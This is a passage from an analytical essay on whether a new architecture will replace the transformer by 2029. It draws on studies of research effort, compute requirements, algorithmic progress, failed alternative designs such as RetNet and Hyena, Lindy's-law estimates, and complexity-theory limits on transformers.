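A field that moves this fast needs rapid growth in research effort even when returns are good. In computer vision, the number of authors has to grow by a factor of 1.6 every nine months, or almost double every year, for efficiency to keep doubling every nine months. If the number of authors grew by only 38% a year, as NeurIPS submissions did in 2025, efficiency would eventually double every 18 months, based on the central estimate. This may be too pessimistic, because a new field starts with few authors and their rapid early growth can overstate the effort it later needs.

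Counting authors also leaves out compute. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to correct for this using data on 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. They estimated how much performance depended on compute and how much on the researchers' skill, which they inferred from publication records. Their results imply that a competitive company doing research with deep learning would spend about five times as large a share of its budget on equipment as US science and engineering does. This supports the argument from investment, because companies can add chips faster than universities can train scientists. But a larger model usually performs better even without a new idea, so part of the measured return to compute may come from size rather than discovery.

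Research has evidently made language models more efficient to train without replacing their architecture, the transformer. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was a transformer, and the transformer was still the standard design seven years later.

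Stockfish is the closest example in these data to a change of architecture. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and used the number of test runs per day to measure effort. More testing went with faster progress ($p = 0.004$), and doubling the tests raised the pace by about 31%. In 2020, efficiency jumped when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted model allowed for sudden jumps, but its simulations seldom produced one like this. The idea production function therefore predicts steady improvement better than it predicts when a new design will arrive.

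### Whether researcher numbers have kept up with difficulty

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander replies that growth in researcher numbers has offset rising difficulty. In the production function, this means $I^{\lambda}$ has usually grown about as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Besiroglu's thesis fits this well, since computer vision research grew tenfold while progress held steady.

The years since 2017 only weakly test his further claim that rapid recruitment into AI research should bring the field's next major advance early. NeurIPS submissions rose almost sevenfold by 2025, which with a square-root return would have raised the illustration's discovery rate to about 2.6 times its starting value. The chance of no advance as important as the transformer in those eight years would then have been about 23% if difficulty had stayed the same, compared with 41% if rising difficulty had cancelled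 the extra effort. The lack of a successor so far therefore favours rising difficulty by less than two to one. Researchers may also have found good designs that nobody tested at scale.

*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI researchers have to master a growing body of earlier work before they can add to it, and suggests that this is one reason new ideas could be getting harder to find. It also notes that more resources could offset this burden.

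### How much compute past innovations needed

Architecture research might escape some of these limits if its experiments need little computation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including architectural changes, training methods and ways of dividing work among chips. For each one, he added up the computation used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

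Training the models in the transformer paper, including the variants trained for comparison, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. This would cost about $90 today, using the same formula and assumptions as for the neolab's training runs in the previous section. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s, or more computation than it took to train GPT-2.

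But the cost has been rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continues to 2028, the median will reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, or about $2.2 million on the same assumptions. A neolab could afford that, but most university groups could not.

This growth could absorb much of the new money. OpenAI's R&D spending rose by a factor of about 2.5 in 2025, and Barnett estimates that computation per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If all the spending had gone on compute, OpenAI could have bought about 3.2 times as much as the year before. With each experiment 2.5 times larger, that would pay for only about a quarter more experiments. The number of experiments may actually grow by more than this, since researchers probably ran larger ones partly because they had more chips. Barnett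 expects they would manage with less compute if they had to.

His figures cover only experiments that appeared in the original papers. They omit failed attempts, earlier research, most of the later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale, and innovations that companies kept secret. The $90 therefore leaves out the cost of the much larger search that led to the published experiments. With that caveat, Barnett's evidence suggests that lack of compute has rarely prevented people from finding new designs. More money may matter most for testing a design after someone has thought of it.

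### Large fields and the attention paid to new ideas

Extra researchers help less if they all work on the same things. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers per year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited, and new papers become less likely to reach that level. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on work everyone knows, and that new ideas appear so quickly that few hold attention long enough to spread.

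The finding is relevant to AI because the field has grown so fast, but it concerns citations rather than the quality of ideas, and a company can adopt a design that few academics cite. A large field can still change quickly, as AI did when the transformer spread through it.

Evidence from AI research also points towards concentration on fewer topics. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured the variety of topics in AI preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Variety increased as deep learning spread, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall. Companies studied a narrower range of topics than universities and public institutions, and elite US universities that often collaborated with companies also had a comparatively narrow range. Smaller universities may have helped preserve variety. The study predates ChatGPT, so it does not measure the effect of the LLM boom. But if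 companies still study a narrower range, investment that moves researchers from universities to companies may give them more compute while reducing the number of approaches they explore.

A larger and more disputed study, *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), covers science as a whole, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Its disruption index runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later work cites it but not the papers it built on, which suggests that it replaced them. Average scores fell sharply over several decades in every broad field studied.

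Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed the fall to faulty data. Some records wrongly list no references, and the index automatically gives those papers the highest score. These records are more common among older papers, so the average falls over time even if science has not changed. Park and colleagues replied that a substantial decline remains when they leave those records out. Because the size of the decline is in dispute and Park's study does not single out AI, it adds little reason to doubt that a new architecture will arrive.

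### The hardware lottery

An idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, even though a rival might be better. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as the name for such cases, and argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to leave the main path of research. Neural networks were once poorly suited to the available hardware. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but large ones became practical only when people began running them on graphics chips.

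The transformer now benefits from the same effect, because its parallel training suits AI chips. Nine years of engineering have also made its software faster, and a new design starts without that work.

Suppose a new architecture needs half as many operations as a transformer for the same result. If less developed software limits it to 20% of peak hardware speed while the transformer reaches 40%, both cost the same to train. A researcher comparing costs would see no advantage and might abandon the design, although better software could later halve its cost.

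More spending can strengthen this advantage or weaken it. When companies buy chips and write software for transformers, they raise the standard a rival has to meet. But the same companies can pay engineers to write fast code for a promising alternative, which a small university group often can't afford. Hybrids face a smaller disadvantage because they keep much of the transformer and its software. The disadvantage is largest for a design that needs a new kind of chip, since chips take years to develop and 2029 is only three years away.

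### Why a laboratory might wait

Alexander expects frontier laboratories to avoid a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. The 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report, about 2.5 times per year, helps explain why. A laboratory that spent a year rebuilding its systems around a design with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 could end up behind where it would have been if it had kept improving its transformer. Some of that year's improvements, such as better data, would also help the new design, which makes switching more attractive. A gain of 10 would justify the delay even if none of those improvements carried over.

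Laboratories may therefore reject a design that is scientifically better but not by enough to justify switching. A company that is already behind has less reason to keep the current design, since copying the leaders is unlikely to put it ahead of them. A neolab whose investors paid for something different has little reason to keep it at all. Developers who keep most of the current design can still replace some layers and measure the result.

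Alexander does not expect this caution to delay AI progress for long. He thinks new paradigms have mattered mainly when an old one stopped improving with scale. If that happened to LLMs, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried proposals they already had, and then scaling would resume where it had stopped.

A few months may be too short for laboratories to switch to a new architecture after progress on transformers stalls. They would need a suitable proposal, fast software for it and enough trial runs to learn whether it works at full size. If they had neglected alternatives while transformers were improving, they would still have much of that work to do. Alexander's account also implies that, if LLMs keep improving until 2029, a better architecture could exist by then that no frontier laboratory has adopted.

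A shortage of compute could change the incentives sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that limits on electricity or capital may slow the growth of computing power. A laboratory that could no longer improve its models by adding compute would have more reason to want an efficient architecture. But it would also have less compute for the experiments needed to find one. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute.

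## What past changes of architecture contributed and how often they came

Language models have fully changed architecture once since 2012, from recurrent networks to transformers. That change provides most of the evidence on how much a new architecture can contribute and how long the next one might take.

### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how fast the compute needed for a given error had fallen. They started from a scaling law and let each passing year make parameters and data more effective:

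$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year a model came out, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are yearly rates of improvement. A newer model with $N$ parameters performs like an older one with $N_{\text{eff}}$ parameters. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3).

This trend, if extended over 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues present that number as a naive extrapolation, though other researchers often quote it. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their method also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

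The transformer itself contributed an estimated 7.2-fold gain (95% range 3.3 to 45.7). Because gains multiply, its share of the total 22,000-fold gain is measured in logarithms. That share is $\ln 7.2 / \ln 22{,}000$, or about 20%, which is roughly two years of progress at the average rate.

This share may be too low because they assumed that transformers lower the loss by the same percentage, 4.6% in their fit, at every size. Under this assumption, the compute-equivalent gain rises only from 6.6-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 7.2-fold at $10^{25}$. If the transformer's advantage really grew with compute, much of that growth would appear in the fit as part of the yearly trend, since compute was also rising every year.

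### Testing the parts of a transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. The figures here are from the paper's revised version.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its effect. They swapped one modern part of a transformer with 3.6 million parameters for an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is weak, since it corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.5%.

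Most of the changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied inside the feed-forward network, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each token's position cut it by a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the vectors before each layer's main computation instead of after it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, and simplifying the rescaling formula cut it by a factor of 1.09. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

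These gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the modern parts reversed at once. Multiplied together, the separate gains in efficiency come to 3.55-fold, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one.

Comparing the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading recurrent design before 2017, gave the same result. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and uses learned gates to control what stays in its fixed-size memory. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Another passage of the revised paper gives 16.66 and 6.28 for this comparison, which leads to the same conclusion.

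Gundlach and colleagues suggest that parts designed to work together perform badly when someone replaces only one, as a modern car would with a Model T engine. If so, ablations exaggerate the value of each part. Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, such as better data and tokenisation, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain at this scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

### How the transformer's advantage grew with compute

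They found a likely explanation when they trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they fitted the lowest loss reached with a given amount of compute:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove. A larger $\alpha$ means the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows.

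| Design | $A$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the refinements that separate them barely changed how well the design scales. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller. Setting its loss equal to that of the 2017-style transformer gives the number of times more compute the LSTM needs, where $C$ is the transformer's compute:

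$$G(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.089/0.067-1} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{-5}\; C^{0.328}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. The advantage is about 6-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP, 29-fold at $10^{17}$ and 1,400-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, the compute budget Gundlach and colleagues use for a leading model of 2023. Using unrounded exponents, they calculate a 1,309-fold advantage at that budget.

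Gundlach and colleagues divide the 1,309-fold gain into two parts. Until 2022, developers followed a rule from OpenAI that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute. The remaining 352-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with a transformer. At 2017 compute, the same replacement produced a gain of about 77-fold.

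| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes to the transformer | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

On a log scale, the transformer's share of the 3,360-fold total gain is $\ln 352 / \ln 3{,}360 = 5.86/8.12$, or about 72%. The share could reasonably be higher, because the 352-fold figure compares a well-proportioned LSTM with a badly proportioned transformer. With both at their best proportions, the change of architecture accounts for the whole 1,309-fold gain, or 88% of the total. If the total were instead 6,930-fold, as given in the paper's abstract, a 352-fold contribution would be about two thirds of it.

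### How far to trust the extrapolation

These shares depend on extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP and the 2023 figures are for about five orders of magnitude more compute. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured result at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed and varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain.

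LSTMs may also scale better than these runs suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. But the training texts in these runs were only 128 tokens long. Ho and colleagues point out that transformers may have a larger advantage on texts of more than 1,000 tokens, so the experiment could understate the gain from switching to transformers.

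An independent result supports a large gain at 2017 scale. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that the transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system at English–French translation with 61 times less compute. That is close to the 77-fold estimate, though some of the reduction came from other improvements made over those three years.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reconsiders his estimate in light of these experiments. He accepts that his method wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. He also gives considerable weight to Gundlach and colleagues' explanation, though he calls their extrapolation heroic. He argues that growing advantages from a few old discoveries can't explain everything, because models improved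 in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the transformer probably contributed far more than any other single architectural change to language models. A comparable successor would contribute much more than the gradual improvements researchers find every year.

### What a growing advantage means for finding a successor

If this explanation is right, measured algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how often researchers find new architectures. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over a standard transformer stays at 2-fold because nobody has discovered anything new. A forecaster who took the 63% as a sign of steady invention would expect a successor to large language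 models too soon.

An advantage that grows with scale also makes an important design harder to recognise early. In the fitted curves, the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer perform equally well at about $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, so a test at that scale would have shown no advantage in switching. Gundlach and colleagues add that a future algorithm could be worse than the transformer at small scales but better at large ones.

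If a new design matched the transformer at $10^{18}$ FLOP and then gained on it as fast as the transformer gained on the LSTM, it would have a 10-fold advantage at $10^{21}$ FLOP and a 200-fold advantage at $10^{25}$. A test run only at $10^{18}$ FLOP would not reveal this advantage.

The larger test is inexpensive, though. At the chip prices and speeds assumed for neolabs, a run of $10^{18}$ FLOP costs about $2 and one of $10^{21}$ about $2,200. Fair comparisons need many runs, but a university group could still afford them. Cost becomes a serious obstacle if a design overtakes the transformer only at around $10^{24}$ FLOP, because most university groups could not afford even one run of that size.

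Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same evidence. As compute grows, a design that scales better gains such a large advantage that even a careless version of it beats a carefully tuned rival. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a bad implementation might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and someone would probably notice. Larger computers may also make previously useless designs useful.

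This argument is one of the better ones for linking investment to discovery, because it applies even to money spent entirely on chips. But for several years laboratories have had computers large enough to reveal an advantage as large as the transformer's, so they would probably have noticed by now if an easily found design had one. The argument is strongest for designs whose advantage would show only with more compute than anyone has yet used to test alternatives.

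### The share of data since 2019

Patel and Han (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which contains useful pages that a trained classifier selected from the wider web.

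The study used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and so could not be compared. At $10^{19}$ FLOP of training, better data improved training efficiency 12.0-fold over the period, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold.

These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings because Patel and Han start with GPT-2, and so measure only what happened after the large change, the switch to transformers. Both studies find that later refinements to the architecture improved efficiency modestly.

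Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, similarly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, total less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less than training GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that the saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. He did not measure these factors but chose them to show that his account is plausible, and he says he is not an expert on training LLMs.

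The 12-fold gain from changing the data in Patel and Han's experiment might shrink at the frontier, because small models benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones do. The gains from data and model design also overlap. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would predict 44-fold.

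Many changes to the transformer did little for efficiency in small runs but were still important because they kept training stable, or made larger models and longer texts practical. By this account, much of the architecture research since 2019 has helped developers use more compute with the transformer, which may have postponed the need to replace it.

One refinement, the mixture-of-experts model, may have been worth much more than these small experiments suggest. It contains many feed-forward networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2-fold gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought cites two other studies, with estimates of 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. The gain grows with compute in both.

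A 7-fold gain would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold and lower the transformer's share from 72% to 63%. It would also mean that a large, scale-dependent improvement came from changing one part of the transformer. Developers who expect more improvements of that kind have less reason to look for a full replacement.

Such changes may be becoming more common. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also credits data with most past gains, but reports that large laboratories had begun to adopt bigger architectural changes than in 2022–2024, when they mostly scaled up models and data. His examples include DeepSeek's compressed form of attention and Google's Gemma 3n. Both still use attention, so they are stronger evidence for further modification than for full replacement.

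### How long the transformer might last

Alexander's Lindy estimate approaches the question from the dates alone. Suppose the transformer will be the standard for $T$ years in total, has been so for $t$ years, and that today is a random moment in that period. The fraction already over, $t/T$, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The period ends within the next $r$ years if $T$ is less than $t+r$, which means that $t/T$ is greater than $t/(t+r)$. The chance of this is

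$$P = 1 - \frac{t}{t+r} = \frac{r}{t+r}$$

With $t = 9$, this gives Alexander's 25% chance within three years. The chance is 5/14, or 36%, within five years and 50% within nine.

The result depends on the starting point. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists landmark discoveries that led to modern LLMs, and the table applies the formula to five of them.

| Landmark | Year | Chance of a comparable advance within three years | Within five years |
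|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) | 1967 | 5% | 8% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16% | 24% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 25% | 36% |
| Training on human feedback, and chatbots | 2022 | 43% | 56% |
| Long reasoning before an answer | 2024 | 60% | 71% |

The 2022 and 2024 advances changed how developers train and use LLMs but kept the transformer. They are relevant to the chance of another large improvement in AI but provide little evidence about a new architecture. Someone who counts every landmark, including these two, would expect another by 2029. For people who think that AI needs to abandon neural networks trained on large amounts of data, one of the first two rows is more suitable, and both give much lower odds.

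Even for an architecture, the starting date is debatable. The transformer appeared in 2017, but most people learned of it through ChatGPT in 2022. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, long before computers and data made it the leading design for language. In 2016, the formula, applied to the LSTM's 1997 publication, would have given a 14% chance of a successor within three years, and the transformer arrived the next year. In 2020, it would have given the three-year-old transformer a 50% chance of being overtaken by 2023, but it was not overtaken. Two cases are too few to judge the formula, but they show how much its estimates can vary.

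Counting past replacements gives a similar estimate and a better sense of its uncertainty. One full replacement in the 14 years since 2012 suggests a yearly rate of 1/14, or a 19% chance of another within three years and 30% within five. Because the estimate rests on a single event, the 95% range for the three-year chance runs from under 1% to about 70%.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law only as a last resort, for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better. He compares it to guessing when a geyser will erupt. A visitor who knows only that the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect another eruption fairly soon, but a geologist with instruments should ignore that guess.

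Forecasters know more about AI architectures than the visitor knows about the geyser, including how many people are searching, what the main candidates are and how they perform. It is also doubtful that the question is being asked at a random moment, since record spending prompted it. Rapid growth in research effort is a reason to raise the 25%, while the rising difficulty of the research and the cost of switching are reasons to lower it. The Lindy figure is a reasonable starting point, but forecasters should revise it substantially after a few good experiments.

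### The delay between discovery and adoption

The formula covers only the discovery of an equally important advance. For a successor to be in wide use by 2029, developers must also have time to build with it. Researchers adopted the transformer quickly after it was published in 2017. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT both used it in 2018. GPT-3 followed in 2020, and ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022.

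Alexander expects the next transition to be shorter because the large computers already exist. If adoption takes one year, the discovery has to come within the next two, and the Lindy chance falls from 25% to 2/11, or 18%. If adoption takes two years, the chance falls to 10%. If it takes as long as the gap between the transformer and ChatGPT, a design that nobody has discovered yet could not arrive in time.

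This delay would be shorter if the transformer's successor has already been designed. The successor could be described in a paper that few people have read, or it could be an improved version of a known design such as Mamba, a fixed-state model from 2023. Most people didn't recognize the transformer's importance in 2017 either. The main uncertainty would then be how existing designs perform at large scale, which researchers can settle by experiment but can't infer from the transformer's age.

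### Announced replacements from 2019 to 2023

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to standard attention since 2019, mostly to avoid computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Five of the best known show what usually happened to these alternatives.

Reformer, which researchers at Google and Berkeley introduced at the start of 2020, sorts tokens into groups with similar queries and keys. The model then computes scores for each token only within its group and its neighbours. Computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but the model can miss a relevant token that lands in another group.

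Facebook's Linformer, from the same year, compresses all the keys and values into a fixed number of summaries. This works when the whole text is available at once, but it works poorly for text generation, because a summary of the whole text mixes in tokens that the model has not yet produced.

Google's Performer, also from 2020, uses random numbers to approximate the softmax. The approximation lets the layer multiply in a different order and keep a table of fixed size, as linear attention does. Using more random features makes the approximation more accurate but slower to compute.

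Hyena (2023), from Stanford University and the Quebec institute Mila, removes attention. It combines tokens with long filters, whose weights depend on how far apart the tokens are, and multiplies the results by signals computed from the text. Its developers reported that it matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and ran 100 times as fast as attention on texts of 64,000. These tests used models with a few hundred million parameters.

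RetNet (2023), from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, made the most direct claim. Its paper's subtitle calls it a successor to the transformer for large language models. RetNet adds a fixed rate of forgetting to linear attention:

$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{T}$$

Here $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, so each token's contribution fades as the text continues, at the same rate whether or not the token is important.

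None of the five replaced the transformer in general-purpose language models. By mid-2023, alternatives had displaced it only in a few niches. Three years later, all eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues examined still had a mechanism for retrieving individual tokens. A hybrid based on Hyena became the architecture of Evo, a biology model trained on DNA. Later fixed-state designs, such as Gated DeltaNet, kept RetNet's forgetting but made the rate depend on the text.

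### Why they did not take over

Proposals for more efficient attention addressed a problem that was smaller than it seemed at the time. In a standard transformer layer, the multiplications by fixed parameters take about $24d^2$ operations per token, and attention to $n$ tokens adds about $4nd$, which is $n/(6d)$ times as many. GPT-3 used vectors with $d = 12{,}288$ entries and read at most 2,048 tokens, so even a substitute for this part of attention that needed no computation would have saved less than 3%. With the same $d$ and 262,000 tokens, this part would take about 3.6 times as many operations as the rest of the layer, which helps explain why developers became more interested in efficient attention once they wanted models to read long documents.

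Engineers also reduced the time and memory that ordinary attention needs. FlashAttention (2022) computes exactly the same result without storing the whole table of scores. Byrnes notes that it made some training runs three times as fast. Other changes reduced the memory needed for old keys and values. A new design therefore had to beat a transformer that kept improving, and the version its paper compared it with was soon out of date.

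Some of the reported gains were probably also overstated. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing an improvement usually reported much larger gains than later comparisons or the Gundlach team's own experiments did. Researchers tend to spend more time tuning their own design than the one they hope to beat.

These failures are a reason to doubt the next announcement, but they are weaker evidence that no successor is possible. If none of 50 proposals has fully replaced the transformer, the chance that a typical one succeeds is probably below 6%. That estimate treats the proposals as independent attempts, though most shared the goal of matching attention with less compute. The transformer succeeded because it also reached a lower loss than earlier designs, by a margin that grew with compute. The estimate may not apply to a new design that does the same.

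The ideas lasted longer than the designs. Researchers published a practical form of linear attention in 2020, and in 2025 Alibaba used a descendant of it to replace some of the standard attention in Qwen3-Next. That took about as long as getting from the transformer paper to ChatGPT.

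## What has been proved about transformers and their rivals

A mathematical proof can cover every design of a given kind, including designs nobody has built, whereas the failure of five proposed replacements doesn't establish what a sixth could do. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog essay, cites several such proofs as evidence that something will succeed the transformer. Some identify weaknesses that a new design could avoid. Others also apply to the transformer's faster rivals, so they count against the most obvious replacements.

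### Problems that need many steps in order

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer handles all the tokens at once, so the number of sequential steps stays the same however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC$^0$. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

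In a shell game with five cups, the task is to find the ball from a text that lists the swaps. Merging neighbouring swaps in pairs halves the list each round, so this method takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. The number of rounds grows with the text, while a transformer's depth stays fixed. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem at every length in one pass, assuming that TC$^0$ is smaller than a related class called NC$^1$. Complexity theorists generally believe this assumption but have not proved it. Under similar assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal show that such transformers also cannot solve systems of linear equations or check whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence.

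These limits apply only to inputs that are long enough. If each round of merging took one layer, 48 layers would be enough for $2^{48}$ swaps, far more than any text contains. But training might not find that solution. In small tests by Merrill and colleagues, a transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew.

The proof also assumes limited numerical precision, but adding precision would not easily avoid the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, while real models use a fixed number. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what is practical.

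Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, a successor would have to give up some of the parallel training that helped the transformer succeed. There still seems to be some room for improvement, though. Merrill and colleagues point out that Mamba is also confined to TC$^0$, but that some newer fixed-state designs can track the swaps and still train in parallel.

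### What intermediate steps add

LLMs rarely have to answer a hard question in one pass, because they can write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that they read back before answering. In the shell game, a model could write down the ball's position after every swap, so it would have to follow only one swap for each new token.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates what a transformer can solve to the number of steps it takes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any system with a fixed number of possible states, including the shell game. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those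 that ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the length.

More steps continue to help. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps $r(n)$, at least as large as the input length $n$, some problems need more:

$$\text{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \text{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

$\text{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems that transformers can solve in about $r(n)$ steps, and $\varepsilon$ can be any positive number. For example, transformers can solve some problems in about $n^{1.1}$ steps that they cannot solve in about $n$ steps.

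Chain of thought therefore removes much of the limit on what a transformer can compute, but it makes the computation slower. A thousand swaps take about a thousand written steps, each needing another pass through the network. A design that could track the swaps while reading would avoid these extra passes, so a successor could still improve on the transformer here. These theorems also cover only what some setting of the parameters can do, not whether training will find that setting.

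### Why exact attention is expensive

The transformer's other well-known weakness is that attention takes roughly quadratic time in the length of its input. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, proved that no method can avoid this for all inputs unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that meet a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can take substantially fewer, such as $2^{0.95n}$, when each condition can involve enough variables. It is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved either.

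A standard argument connects satisfiability to comparing pairs of lists. A problem with 40 variables can be split into two halves of 20, each with $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible settings. Each setting becomes a list of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every condition it fails to meet. The problem has a solution exactly when a list from one half and a list from the other have no 1 in the same place. Comparing all the pairs takes about $2^{40}$ steps. A method that could compare $N$ lists with $N$ others in $N^{1.9}$ steps would take $2^{38}$, or $2^{0.95n}$ for $n$ variables, which would disprove the hypothesis.

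Duman Keles and colleagues then showed that fast attention would provide such a method. They took a closely related problem, finding a pair of lists that share at least a certain number of 1s, and turned the lists into queries and keys. They scaled the scores so that each extra shared 1 multiplies a pair's weight by $n^2$, where $n$ is now the number of lists on each side. With 1,000 lists on each side, one qualifying pair weighs at least 1,000 times as much as 1,000 near misses together. Anyone who could compute attention's output quickly could therefore quickly tell whether such a pair exists.

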